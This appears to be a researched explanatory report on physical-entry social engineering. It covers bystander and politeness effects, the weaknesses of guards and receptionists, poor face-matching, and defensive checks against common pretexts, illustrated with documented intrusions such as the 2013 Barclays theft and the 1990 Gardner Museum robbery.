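Asking for a badge is difficult on every term. The person is a stranger, so *D* is high. He may be a senior manager from another office, so *P* is uncertain and possibly high. The question interrupts him and implies that he might not belong there, so it threatens both kinds of face. The theory predicts that employees will find it hardest to challenge someone who looks important, and that a junior employee will find it harder than a senior one. But Brown and Levinson developed the theory to explain how people phrase things, and its terms have no units, so it can't predict how many employees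 will speak up.

Separate experiments have studied the suspicion implied by questioning someone. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) defines its title term as the worry that turning down someone's advice will look like an accusation. Its main example is a doctor who recommends a treatment and mentions that he earns a fee from it. The patient now trusts the advice less, but refusing it would suggest that the doctor is corrupt.

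In an experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, a man in business-casual clothes paid passengers to fill in a survey and let them choose between $5 in cash and a lottery worth $4.72 on average. With no advice from him, 8 percent chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20 percent did. When he also admitted that he would get a small bonus if they took it, 42 percent did, although these passengers trusted him less. When he mentioned some risk instead of the bonus, only 17 percent chose the lottery, so the longer conversation did not cause the rise to 42 percent.

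This evidence is striking but has weaknesses. The whole increase came from women, who went from 15 to 47 percent, while men stayed at about 30 percent. On the questionnaire, passengers who had heard about the bonus reported only slightly more insinuation anxiety than the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Some may have wanted the man to get his bonus, a motive that Sah and colleagues had already documented in *The Burden of Disclosure*. And in three earlier experiments with imaginary doctors, people reported more insinuation anxiety after a disclosure but were no more likely to follow the advice, and sometimes less likely. The feeling is well established, but the evidence that it changes behavior comes mostly from the ferry study.

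Asking a stranger for a badge is both a refusal and an insinuation, because the employee keeps the door closed until the stranger answers, and the only reason to ask is that the stranger might be lying. Schlund and colleagues argue that refusals in general risk implying something bad about the person who asked. How strong the implication is depends on local custom. A badge request implies nothing about the stranger where everyone shows a badge every time, but it is an insult where employees challenge only people who look suspicious, and the insult gets worse as challenges become rarer. This makes the habit hard to revive one employee at a time once an office has let it lapse.

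Experience can also mislead employees into thinking they don't need to challenge strangers. Suppose an employee meets 500 unfamiliar people at the door in a year, and one of them is an intruder. Challenging them all would embarrass 499 colleagues and visitors to catch one person, while an employee who challenges nobody will be right 499 times and will probably never find out about the intruder.

### When other people are nearby

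Having many people in a corridor may not make it more likely that someone will challenge a stranger, because each person can assume that someone else will do it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in 1968 by having students talk over an intercom, where one of the voices, a recording, appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening.

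People also look to one another to decide whether anything is wrong. Bohns and Flynn (2013), in *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work*, list this among the classic findings on the influence of peers. If five people walk past a man without a badge and don't react, the sixth has reason to think the man is a known visitor, though the first five may have been reasoning the same way.

Later studies support the bystander effect but narrow it. A 2011 review by Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled experiments with more than 7,000 participants and found that bystanders reduce helping overall, but less so in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were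 present. Both findings can be true because a larger group has more potential helpers, even if each person is less likely to act.

Suppose an employee who meets a stranger alone has a 20 percent chance of challenging him. If ten employees each kept that chance and acted independently, at least one would challenge him 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If sharing the responsibility cut each person's chance to 5 percent, the figure would still be 40 percent. The group is less likely than the lone employee to challenge him only if each person's chance falls below about 2 percent. That is unlikely in a street fight, but it is a real possibility with a quiet man in a corridor, because he gives much weaker cause for alarm and the review suggests that bystanders hold one another back most in such situations.

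Writers on social engineering have readily adopted these ideas. The 350 terms that *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compiled from more than 450 studies include "bystander effect" and "diffusion of responsibility." This shows how widely the terms have spread, but it isn't evidence that the effects occur at office doors.

Colleagues' habits probably matter more than their number. Bohns and Flynn describe an experiment in which researchers hung notices on front doors in a Californian community. Telling residents how much energy their neighbors were saving changed their behavior far more than telling them about the benefit to the environment. Yet when the researchers surveyed another community, people rated their neighbors' behavior as the least likely to influence them. Bohns and Flynn also cite the finding that asking people not to litter is useless if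 they can see others littering. A sign that forbids piggybacking will be just as useless if employees see everyone holding the door open.

### Looking as if one belongs

An employee who is unsure about a stranger has to rely on appearances. In Leonard Bickman's 1974 experiments on uniforms, young men dressed as civilians, milkmen or guards stopped pedestrians in Brooklyn and told them to do small things, such as pick up a paper bag from the street. Pedestrians obeyed the guard most often, although a guard has no more right than a milkman to tell people to pick up litter. Brad Bushman got a similar result in 1984 with a man dressed as a firefighter.

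These were requests to do something trivial on a public street. At a door, clothing also suggests why the person is there. A uniform or a tool bag suggests an employer and an errand, while ordinary office clothes suggest that no explanation is needed. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues call this mechanism "commonality", meaning that someone who appears to belong to a group inherits the trust its members give one another. They add that attackers gain when people judge quickly by such cues instead of examining what they have been told. These cues are not hard to obtain, and they don't show that anyone in the building is expecting the wearer, which a call to the supposed host can establish.

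People obey real authorities more often than they obey someone in a costume. Sommers and Bohns cite 2006 police records from Los Angeles, in which 16,225 of 16,228 drivers agreed when officers asked to search them. People who were offered a bonus for guessing that number accurately guessed 65 percent of drivers on average. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, as Bohns and Flynn recount, about 65 percent of participants kept giving what they thought were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Outsiders Milgram asked had predicted that about one in a thousand would do so, though a later group guessed 39 percent.

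Drivers may fear what happens if they refuse an officer, and Milgram's experimenter kept pressing participants who protested. A visitor in overalls can neither punish a refusal nor keep up that kind of pressure, so the compliance in these cases is an upper limit on what a disguise can achieve. GAO's agents came close to that limit in 2000 because the guards they deceived believed they were real police.

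### Do the findings hold in offices?

Employees could be more or less likely than pedestrians to refuse a stranger. They have a duty to protect the building, a rule to point to and perhaps a job to lose, all of which should make refusing easier. But they also have to keep working with the people they offend, whereas someone who refuses a stranger in the street will probably never see him again.

The closest evidence from a workplace comes from the Netherlands. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, reports that 3 percent of academic researchers in a survey there said they would give a stranger their office key, but when a stranger actually asked employees for their keys, 59 percent handed them over. Different people answered the survey and faced the request, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups. Sommers and Bohns ruled that out in the phone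 experiment by assigning students at random, and found an even larger gap.

The Dutch result supports the account's main point, that ordinary employees comply with a stranger's direct request much more often than they expect. It also shows that the pressure has limits, since four in ten employees kept their keys, compared with three of 103 students who kept their phones. The requests differed too much for an exact comparison, but it would be wrong to conclude from the laboratory result that nearly everyone in an office will comply.

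So if a company asks its employees whether they would challenge a stranger and they all say yes, it learns only that they know the rule. It needs a covert test to find out what they would do.

Some evidence from offices also suggests that colleagues influence each other. In two samples of advertising agency employees that Bohns and Flynn discuss, people's beliefs about their peers' attitudes and behavior were the best predictor of how often they padded expenses, hid errors or called in sick to take a day off. Their beliefs about their bosses' views were a weaker predictor. This was a correlation, and people who pad their expenses may prefer to believe that everyone does. Still, it suggests that employees decide whether to hold the door by watching the person in front of them, regardless of the security policy.

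The evidence is weakest on whether employees challenge strangers who ask them for nothing. Almost all of these experiments involve a person making a request that the employee has to answer. When a stranger is already walking down a corridor, an employee can avoid the awkward conversation by doing nothing. On this account, challenges in corridors should be even rarer than refusals at a door. In 26 GAO tests, staff confronted the investigator carrying the vodka bottle only once, which fits the prediction, though in some of those tests nobody may have noticed the bottle.

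### Why inner doors add less than expected

Suppose a building has three doors, and staff who check properly stop half of all intruders at each one. If the checks are independent, 12.5 percent of intruders get through all three.

But an employee on an upper floor knows that there is a reception desk downstairs, and presumes that anyone who has come this far has been through it. Let *c* be the share of occasions on which staff at the two inner doors check at all. An intruder then passes each inner door with probability 1 − *c*/2, and passes all three with probability

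0.5 × (1 − *c*/2)²

Suppose a stranger must pass three doors, staff always check at the outer one, and each check stops half of strangers. If staff at the two inner doors also always check, the stranger has a 12.5 percent chance of getting through all three. If they check half the time, the chance is about 28 percent. If they never check, it is 50 percent, because the inner doors add no protection.

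The presumption is hard to argue with because it is partly correct. People on the upper floor are less likely to be intruders than people in the street. But if one in 1,000 people who come to the reception desk is an intruder, and the desk stops half of all intruders, about one in 2,000 people upstairs is still an intruder. That would justify slightly less suspicion, but employees who stop checking altogether are acting as if there were no intruders upstairs.

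A better front desk can make the innermost room less safe. Suppose the company improves reception so that only 20 percent of intruders get past it. If the inner checks continue as before, an intruder's chance of passing all three doors falls from 12.5 to 5 percent. If staff upstairs hear of the improvement and stop checking, it rises to 20 percent. Visitor passes can have the same effect, and the no-escort passes that guards gave GAO's agents in 2000 probably did. To keep the layers independent, someone at each door has to check the visitor against something other than the previous person's decision, such as that room's access list or the visitor's supposed host.

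## Why do receptionists and guards accept false stories, and which checks expose them?

Receptionists and guards admit impostors even though controlling entry is part of their job. Like everyone else, they are reluctant to offend people, and the way employers organize their work often makes this reluctance worse. They also rely on comparing faces with photos and judging whether stories sound right, and both checks are weaker than they seem.

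### Two jobs at one desk

A receptionist is often the first person a client or job applicant meets, and the company wants those visitors to feel welcome. In the same short conversation, the receptionist is supposed to treat each of them as a possible impostor until someone confirms the visit. "Who are you here to see?" is a polite question, but it works as a security check only if the visitor has to supply the answer. A receptionist who suggests a name to help a hesitant visitor may be giving an impostor the answer.

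Companies notice a receptionist who keeps visitors waiting much sooner than one who lets impostors in. A client who waits in the lobby for ten minutes complains to the person he came to see, who complains to the receptionist's manager. When an impostor gets in, usually nobody complains because nobody knows. If a theft is discovered weeks later, there may be nothing to connect it with a particular visitor. Receptionists who respond sensibly to the complaints they receive will become more welcoming and less suspicious over time.

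Taking the decision away from receptionists can resolve the conflict between welcoming visitors and screening them, whereas telling them to be more suspicious doesn't. If the desk issues a pass only after the host has confirmed the visit, the receptionist can be friendly to everyone, because friendliness no longer gets anyone in. This fails if receptionists may skip the call for people who seem important or rushed, since impostors try to seem that way. Paques (2012), in *Social engineering*, an article about tests by the consulting firm KPMG, writes that invoking a senior person often works very well, especially combined with time pressure. The employee then believes that a careful check would obstruct someone powerful.

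### Guards and their orders

Guards usually work from post orders, written instructions for a particular post. Many work for a security company rather than the organization whose building they protect. Some of the most detailed public evidence on such guards comes from the US government. The Federal Protective Service (FPS) oversees about 13,000 contract guards at roughly 2,500 federal buildings, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025). Private companies hire and train them.

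Post orders help only if guards know them. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed 258 inspections in which the Federal Protective Service (FPS), part of the department, had found something wrong. In 218 of them, guards didn't know their operating procedures, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says*. In Pittsburgh in 2022, a guard told a visitor to leave a gun in the bushes before coming back inside.

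The Pittsburgh guard was improvising, and a good pretext makes guards improvise too. Paques lists unexpected situations among the testers' standard tricks, because they prevent guards from following their usual routine. Orders can't cover every story, but they can require the guard to keep the visitor outside and call a named supervisor when a story isn't covered.

The department objected that the inspector general had looked at less than 1 percent of post visits, the ones that had gone badly. The objection is fair, and the 218 cases don't show that most guards don't know their orders. But the results of covert tests of the same workforce were much worse than those of the inspections. In 2024, GAO investigators carried bags containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife into 14 federal buildings. Guards detected the item in 14 of 27 tests. In the 488 usable records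 of FPS's own covert tests from fiscal years 2020 to 2023, guards also missed the item about half the time.

These tests measured bag screening. Nobody presented a false identity or a false reason for being there, so the results can't show how often the guards would have accepted one. They do show that a guard and a screening procedure at the entrance don't guarantee a careful check, even for prohibited items, which guards find fairly often. Guards found more than 750,000 of them over those four years, or about 75 per building per year, whereas most guards have probably never knowingly met an impostor.

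FPS has also learned little from the failures. Its database lists "human factor" as the reason in more than 80 percent of the 488 cases, but when GAO read the descriptions, it found several with a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment or a badly conducted second search. The remedy often didn't fit the failure either. Some guards who had missed a simulated bomb were retrained in screening sensitive areas of the body. FPS had let the security companies choose the training, and they could simply put a guard in the next scheduled course. FPS has had to approve retraining plans since August 2023, but GAO's May 2026 updates still list all of its recommendations as open.

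Staff shortages add time pressure. Internal Revenue Service officials told GAO that a lack of guards had closed some entrances and increased traffic at the ones that stayed open. The service closed 30 of its taxpayer offices for a full day because it lacked guards, and the Social Security Administration reported 510 closures of several hours or more. A guard doing two people's work with a line at the door has a strong reason to accept a plausible answer, since each call to verify a story makes everyone else wait.

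The Federal Protective Service (FPS) designed an electronic system to verify remotely that a qualified guard was at each post, but officials couldn't use it to identify the guards on duty during tests by the Government Accountability Office. FPS still tracked guards' credentials on paper.

### Why looking at a photo is a weak check

Comparing a visitor's face with a photo feels easy because people are very good at it with faces they know, but they are much worse with strangers. Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?* describes a 2011 experiment in which people sorted 40 photos of two Dutch celebrities, making one pile for each person they thought they saw. Almost all the Dutch participants made two piles, while British participants made 7.5 on average. Photos of one stranger can look like several people, and a guard who knows this can easily excuse a photo that doesn't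 quite match.

In 1997, Kemp, Towell and Pike tested how well supermarket cashiers could match shoppers to the photos on their credit cards. Times Higher Education reported at the time that 44 students went shopping with the cards. Some photos were recent and accurate, some showed the student with a changed appearance, and others showed a different person who did or didn't resemble the student. Cashiers accepted about half of the fraudulent cards and turned away many genuine ones, even though they knew about the study and the researchers had warned them to watch out. *Who is the Usual Suspect?* (Taubert, van Golde and Verstraten, 2017) reports that the cashiers rejected only 36 percent of the cards showing a look-alike and accepted more than 30 percent of the cards showing someone who looked different.

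Passport officers, who compare faces for a living, also make mistakes. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 of them at their own desks in Sydney. The officers had ten seconds to compare each student who came to the desk with a photo on the screen. They accepted 14 percent of the wrong photos and rejected 6 percent of the right ones. Officers with long careers did no better than recent recruits.

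The task was easier than real work in two ways. The photos were only days old, and the researchers could choose each "impostor" photo from only 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real impostor can look for a card belonging to someone similar. In a second test, White and colleagues had 27 officers and 38 students compare new photos with two-year-old ones or with photos from current official documents. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and they recognized only 71 percent of the genuine pairs as the same person. A guard this strict with old badge photos would turn away more than a quarter of the staff, so guards have to be more lenient, which lets in more impostors.

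Some officers made no errors, while others scored below 70 percent on tasks where guessing would give 50. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff for their ability to match faces. The officers had been trained to compare faces feature by feature, but they did no better than untrained people. They also rarely found out whether a decision had been right, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

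Studies of other professionals have had mixed results. In *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, Papesh tested more than 800 notaries, who check identity before witnessing signatures, and found that they did no better than untrained people. But in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) cite a study in which German passport officers outperformed novices. Officers with longer service did worse, which suggests that initial training may have helped more than experience.

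### When impostors are rare

In most of these experiments, half of the photos don't match the person, but at a real entrance almost all of them do, which may make mismatches harder to catch. Papesh and Goldinger (2014) showed people pairs of photos and varied how often the two faces belonged to different people. Participants missed about 25 percent of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. Papesh reports in Scientific American that neither asking people how certain they were nor giving them a second look at some pairs solved the problem.

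Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, replicated the effect with students and found that it was larger when the photos were taken further apart in time. Telling participants whether each answer was right also increased the effect, perhaps because it drew their attention to how rare mismatches were. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested people who check identity cards at work. Their largest experiment compared members of the public and bar staff with a group of security guards, police officers, and border and airport officers. All were more likely to miss a mismatch when mismatches were rare, and the professionals did no better than the public.

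Professionals who used digital aids at work, such as document scanners, accepted the wrong face about 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't, although the experiment provided no aids. This result is tentative because only about 60 people reported using aids, and the aids varied widely. One possible explanation is that users come to assume that a card the scanner confirms as genuine belongs to the person presenting it, even though a borrowed card would also pass the scan.

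Not every study finds that people miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes two earlier studies in which performance didn't differ significantly with the frequency of mismatches. The thesis *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables* pooled the research and found no significant effect overall, and its follow-up experiment found a smaller effect when people knew how rare mismatches were. Studies agree more on the finding that people lean towards answering "same person" when most pairs match. It is well established that people match strangers' faces poorly, but less certain how much worse they do when impostors are rare. The experiments also can't reproduce the conditions at an office door, where a guard may see thousands of genuine visitors before meeting one impostor.

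Face recognition software helps, but people don't make full use of it. Mueller and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatched, along with the verdicts of a system that got every pair right. They told participants that the system had been over 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests. The verdicts improved participants' accuracy, but participants often overruled them, and none matched the system's perfect score. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more inclined to answer "match" than those who also saw the system's similarity score. A company that installs such a system should therefore show guards the similarity score and decide in advance whether a guard may overrule a mismatch.

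### Why guards learn to ignore their suspicions

A second problem is that impostors are rare, so even a guard who is an excellent judge would flag mostly genuine visitors. Suppose one visitor in 10,000 is an impostor, and a guard flags 80 percent of impostors and 1 percent of genuine visitors for further checks. Among 10,000 visitors, the guard will flag 0.8 impostors on average and about 100 genuine visitors, or about 125 genuine visitors for every impostor flagged.

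At a desk with 50 visitors a day and 250 working days a year, the guard would catch one impostor a year and wrongly stop someone every other day, so nearly every suspicion would turn out to be a mistake. The guard hears about these mistakes from the visitor and perhaps from an annoyed host, but probably never finds out about the impostor who gets through about once every four years.

Guards who draw this conclusion will become more reluctant to flag anyone. Suppose the guard now flags only 0.1 percent of genuine visitors, but also only half of the impostors. Wrongful stops fall from 125 a year to about 12, and complaints fall with them. The number of flags per impostor caught drops from 126 to 21, so the guard's suspicions look more accurate. But impostors now get in more often, more than once every two years, and neither the guard nor the employer can easily see this.

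The guard in this example is also more accurate than the Sydney passport officers. A guard with their error rates would flag 86 percent of impostors but also 6 percent of genuine visitors, or about 700 flags for each impostor caught.

Whether 126 flags are too many depends on what happens after each one. If a flag leads to an accusation, few guards will tolerate being wrong 125 times. If it leads to a three-minute phone call, catching an impostor takes a little over six hours of calls, which is worth the time for a building that holds something valuable. Calling about all 12,500 visitors would take 625 hours a year, but it would also catch the impostors who had aroused no suspicion, provided the call always exposed them. Hosts can make most of those calls unnecessary by registering their visitors in advance, because the desk then has to call only about people who are not on the list.

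### Four kinds of pretext

In many of the false stories told at reception desks, the visitor claims to be a contractor, a courier, a new hire, or an inspector or police officer. ISACA lists delivery people, IT technicians and employees among the roles that testers play. In each case, the visitor supplies the evidence, such as clothing, paperwork or a confident manner, so a useful check has to rely on another source.

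The face-matching studies tested thousands of people, but few published trials have measured how well visitor, contractor and delivery checks work. A good trial would send testers with the same false story to randomly chosen desks, half of which required a call to the host, and count how many got in. Until then, the case for these checks rests on reasoning and on individual break-ins where nobody made them. Even if a phone call would have stopped a break-in, a rule requiring the call might not have, because staff may ignore the rule. If a call exposes 95 percent of impostors but busy staff make it only 60 percent of the time, the rule stops 57 percent. In that case, getting staff to call every time would stop far more impostors than improving the call itself.

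Buildings constantly need repairs, and the contractors who do them are usually strangers to the receptionist. They have good reasons to enter plant rooms and other places where ordinary visitors don't go, and a fault makes delay seem irresponsible. Paques got into the restricted areas of a bank by claiming to be checking for a water leak, and the staff were happy to have been warned. They could have checked with the building's own maintenance desk, which had sent nobody.

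The usual check is a work order, a record of the job that the company creates before the visitor arrives. The receptionist confirms it with the employee who requested the work, using a telephone number from the company's own directory because a number on the visitor's paperwork may reach an accomplice. The order should state where and when the work will take place, so that the receptionist can tell which areas the visitor needs to enter. A work order proves only that someone is due to come, so an impostor who knows about a real appointment could still take the technician's place. To prevent this, the contractor's office can send technicians' names in advance, or the receptionist can call the office on the number in the contract.

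Confirmation has to come from someone with independent knowledge of the visit. Paques and a colleague entered a high-security data center dressed as Sinterklaas, the Dutch Saint Nicholas, and his helper. The guard at the outer checkpoint consulted colleagues inside before letting them in, but the testers had already given security false notice of the visit, so the guards could easily have been confirming the testers' own story to one another. A call to the department supposedly organizing the event would have exposed the story as false.

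Checking with the host will sometimes delay a real repair. A company can shorten the delay by keeping a maintenance manager on call at all hours, so that a night guard has someone to ask. If water is coming through the ceiling, a member of the building's staff can go in with the technician while the guard makes the call.

Receptionists have little reason to doubt that a courier's delivery is real. Couriers come often and stay briefly, different people may come each day, and the parcel seems to explain the visit. Employees may also be expecting a delivery. Checking each courier's identity would be slow and would achieve little, since even a real courier doesn't need to walk around the offices.

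Companies can avoid the problem by taking deliveries at a separate point, such as a mail room or a counter outside the controlled door, where staff sign for parcels and couriers go no further. Nobody then has to decide whether the courier is genuine, so this check depends less on judgment than the others against these four pretexts, though it does nothing about what is in the parcel. It usually fails when companies make exceptions for someone who has to bring in heavy furniture, install a machine or hand a document to a named person. The recipient can come out to collect the document, and the company can treat installers as contractors, with a work order and an escort.

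An intruder may pose as a new hire. Real employees on their first day have no badge, don't know the rules and may look lost, and nobody recognizes them. These signs would be suspicious in anyone else, but they make a new hire's story more believable. Colleagues also remember their own first day and want to be kind. Company records may also be late, and a receptionist who has seen that happen will treat a name missing from the list as little proof of a lie.

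When someone claims to be a new employee, the receptionist can check by having their manager come to reception and meet them. The manager should be the one listed in the personnel department's record of people starting that day, since an impostor can easily find out some manager's name. A manager who interviewed the new employee also has an easier task than someone matching a stranger's face, because people are much better at recognizing faces they know. But one short interview doesn't make a face truly familiar, and a manager who hired someone by telephone can't recognize them any better than the receptionist can. In that case, the company can ask for a photo during recruitment and have the personnel department compare it with identity documents before the first day, when nobody is waiting at the desk.

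The same approach works for someone who claims to be a colleague from another office and to have forgotten their badge. The receptionist finds the person in the staff directory and calls the manager listed there. None of these checks helps if the company has hired the impostor, because the manager will confirm the visit in good faith.

Someone posing as an inspector or police officer can seem to have a right to enter, while most visitors have to ask permission. Refusing may look like obstruction, and the guard may fear personal consequences. Guards also know that inspections can be unannounced, so the lack of an appointment doesn't count against the visitor. In 2000, GAO agents exploited this deference with credentials that looked nothing like real ones. Better-looking credentials wouldn't prove much either, because a guard who rarely sees a real badge has nothing to compare them with, and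 Paques shows a badge that costs a few dollars.

While the visitor waits at the desk, the guard should confirm their identity with the agency that issued the credentials, using a phone number the company found for itself. The guard should also ask whether the agency sent this officer to this address, since the name and badge number could belong to a real officer who is somewhere else. These checks delay an inspector without refusing them anything, and a guard will find it easier to insist on the delay if the post orders require it and a lawyer or senior manager takes over the conversation.

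Guards shouldn't delay police or firefighters who are responding to a real emergency, but an impostor may falsely claim there is one. The building often has its own evidence of an emergency, such as an alarm or an employee who made the emergency call. If it has none, the guard can call the emergency dispatcher while a colleague goes in with them.

### Staying with the visitor

An escort keeps visitors away from valuables and can also expose a false technician, who has to do convincing work while the escort watches. This works best if the escort knows the equipment. Someone from the team that ordered the repair may notice that the visitor has opened the wrong cabinet, but an employee who happened to be free probably won't.

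Escorting fails when it becomes a formality, as it did in 2000 when GAO's agents went to the restroom alone. One escort can't watch two workers in different rooms, or watch anyone while answering email. Escorts need to know where a visitor may go and what the visitor may touch, and companies need to give them time to do the job. An escort who is called away should hand the visitor over to a named colleague or take the visitor back to reception.

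## Do real thieves and spies enter this way?

Thieves have talked their way into banks, data centers and museums, and some stole a great deal. Proven cases of spies doing the same are much harder to find. Security testers get into at least half of the buildings they try, but their success rate doesn't measure how many thieves and foreign agents try.

### A false engineer at Barclays, 2013

On April 4, 2013, a man entered a Barclays branch in Swiss Cottage, north London, and claimed he was there to fix computers. Cluley's *How bank hackers stole £1.25 million* names him as Darius Bolder and says he got into the back office, where he connected a small device to a computer. The device let accomplices in a nearby hotel record staff passwords and control the computer. They made 128 transfers, worth £1,252,490, from six business accounts.

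The Metropolitan Police said he got in by using the false story (The Register, 2013). Branch staff could have exposed it by calling the bank's IT department to ask whether it had sent anyone.

Barclays reported the theft the same day and recovered more than £600,000, according to The Journal. But in July another gang member got into a different Barclays branch, and the gang stole £90,000 by a similar method. Reporting an intrusion therefore protects a company's other buildings only if the warning reaches the people at their doors and changes what they do.

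The gang's third target, in September, was a Santander branch. Finextra reports that police raided the address where the gang was trying to make the transfers and arrested several people. In April 2014 a London court sentenced nine men to a total of 24 years and nine months (Softpedia, 2014). The leader, Tony Colston-Hayter, got five and a half years, according to SC Magazine. The gang had also bought more than £1 million of goods with payment cards from stolen mail, so we can't tell from these sentences how long the men would have got for the bank thefts alone.

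### False police at a Verizon data center, 2007

On the evening of December 6, 2007, three to five men dressed as police officers came to a Verizon Business data center in King's Cross, London. They told a staff member they were investigating reports of people on the roof. Data Center Knowledge reports that the site had uniformed guards, but the men talked their way in. They tied up the staff and took computer hardware. The Register (2007) reports that five staff were on site and one needed treatment for shock. Real officers arrived about an hour after the robbers.

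The size of the loss is uncertain. The police confirmed only that the robbers took motherboards, while newspapers put the value at more than $4 million. Information Age's *Thieves strike London data centre* puts it at about £2 million and reports that Verizon admitted a "service interruption." Detectives appealed for witnesses, but any later arrests or recovery of the hardware seem to have received little coverage.

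The staff could have kept the men outside while they called the police and asked whether officers were on their way. They could also have checked the roof themselves.

### False police at the Gardner Museum, 1990

At 1:24 a.m. on March 18, 1990, two men in police uniforms rang the bell of the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston and said they had come about a disturbance. The night watchman buzzed them in. Klein, writing for History.com, reports that the watchman had been trained to call police headquarters first and confirm the officers' names and badge numbers. He was 23 and had given notice a few days earlier.

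The men had him summon the only other guard and handcuffed both guards in the basement. They took 13 works of art, including Vermeer's *The Concert* and Rembrandt's *Christ in the Storm on the Sea of Galilee*. PBS reports that they also took the security videotapes and that some later tips pointed to a network of Boston-area criminals. The works are still missing after more than 36 years. The Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum offers $10 million for their return and says the investigation is active.

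The museum already had the right check, a call to the police, but the watchman skipped it. He could open the door alone by pressing a button, without making the call first.

In both false-police cases, the pretext only got the men through the door. They then used force, and the guards soon knew they had made a mistake. The Barclays theft depended on staff still believing the engineer after he had left, so it is a better model for someone who wants to copy information. But the missing money still revealed the theft within a day. If the gang had only copied customer records, the balances would have been correct and the bank might not have looked for a device.

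### Intrusions in 2026

Impostors still get into places with weaker security than a data center. In June 2026, Miami police arrested a man who they say worked as a guard at a World Cup fan festival for three days, wearing a badge and a ballistic vest, before anyone noticed. WPLG's *Fake security guard donned badge, ballistic vest carrier at FIFA Fan Festival* (2026) reports that he was unemployed and had outstanding warrants. A supervisor could have caught him on the first day by checking a list of the guards on duty.

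In August, police near Atlanta accused a man of dressing as an internet technician and tampering with a gym's service so that he earned money whenever the gym paid its bill. WSB-TV's *Fake tech stole gym's internet* (2026) reports that he faces charges from at least four police agencies in the area. The gym could have checked his story by calling its internet provider at the number on an old bill.

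Some thieves avoid staffed buildings and their reception desks by stealing data-center equipment from trucks. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) describes thefts from trucks traveling from Silicon Valley to Southern California. The thieves stage crashes because a driver has to stop after one.

The outsiders who made the news at AI companies used no deception. In April 2026, according to the Department of Justice, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive and then tried to break the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair. OpenAI's security team advised employees to "not let anyone tailgate into the building," in a message quoted in Slashdot's *Suspect Arrested for Allegedly Throwing Molotov Cocktail at Sam Altman's Home*. The advice shows that the team considered tailgating a risk, but it isn't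 evidence that anyone had done it.

*S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested four protesters blocking the doors of Anthropic's San Francisco lobby on November 19, the day the company's shares began trading. Protesters usually want to be seen, so they have little use for a pretext once they reach the door.

The most serious recent case involves an employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint, which alleges that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around September 28, 2026. Staff found it two days later.

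Alfozan had no authority to use the room, which had no camera at the time. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near it almost a dozen times that month. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on October 9. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

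Whether he was working for a government is disputed. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and in October a judge ordered him held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On November 24 the same judge granted him release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government.

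His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. He has not been convicted, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors were due to ask a judge on December 3 to return him to custody.

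None of these cases is a theft of model weights by someone who tailgated, piggybacked or used a pretext to get in, and no such theft appears to be publicly documented.

### Is physical entry rare or just hidden?

The public record may be short because few people try to enter this way, since attacking over a network is easier and safer. A remote attacker can try many companies from a country that will not extradite him, while an intruder can try only one building at a time, is seen by witnesses and cameras, and may be arrested on the spot.

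A simple comparison shows when this argument holds. Let *p* be the chance of success in person and *m* the chance of success remotely. Let *q* be the chance of arrest in person, *V* the value of the theft to the thief and *C* the cost of arrest to the thief. If remote attacks carry no risk of arrest and both kinds cost the same to attempt, going in person is the better choice when

(*p* − *m*) × *V* > *q* × *C*

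Suppose an intruder succeeds 50 percent of the time in person and 40 percent of the time remotely, with a 20 percent chance of arrest in person. He should go in person only if the prize is worth more than twice what he would lose by being arrested. If better network security cuts his remote chance to 10 percent, the prize needs to be worth only more than half that loss. So even if physical entry is rare now, it could become more common at companies that secure their networks well but don't improve security at their doors.

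The Barclays theft combined the two methods. One man took the risk of visiting the branch, and his accomplices carried out the rest of the theft from a hotel. The Journal accurately calls it a "cyber attack," but anyone counting physical intrusions could miss a case with that label.

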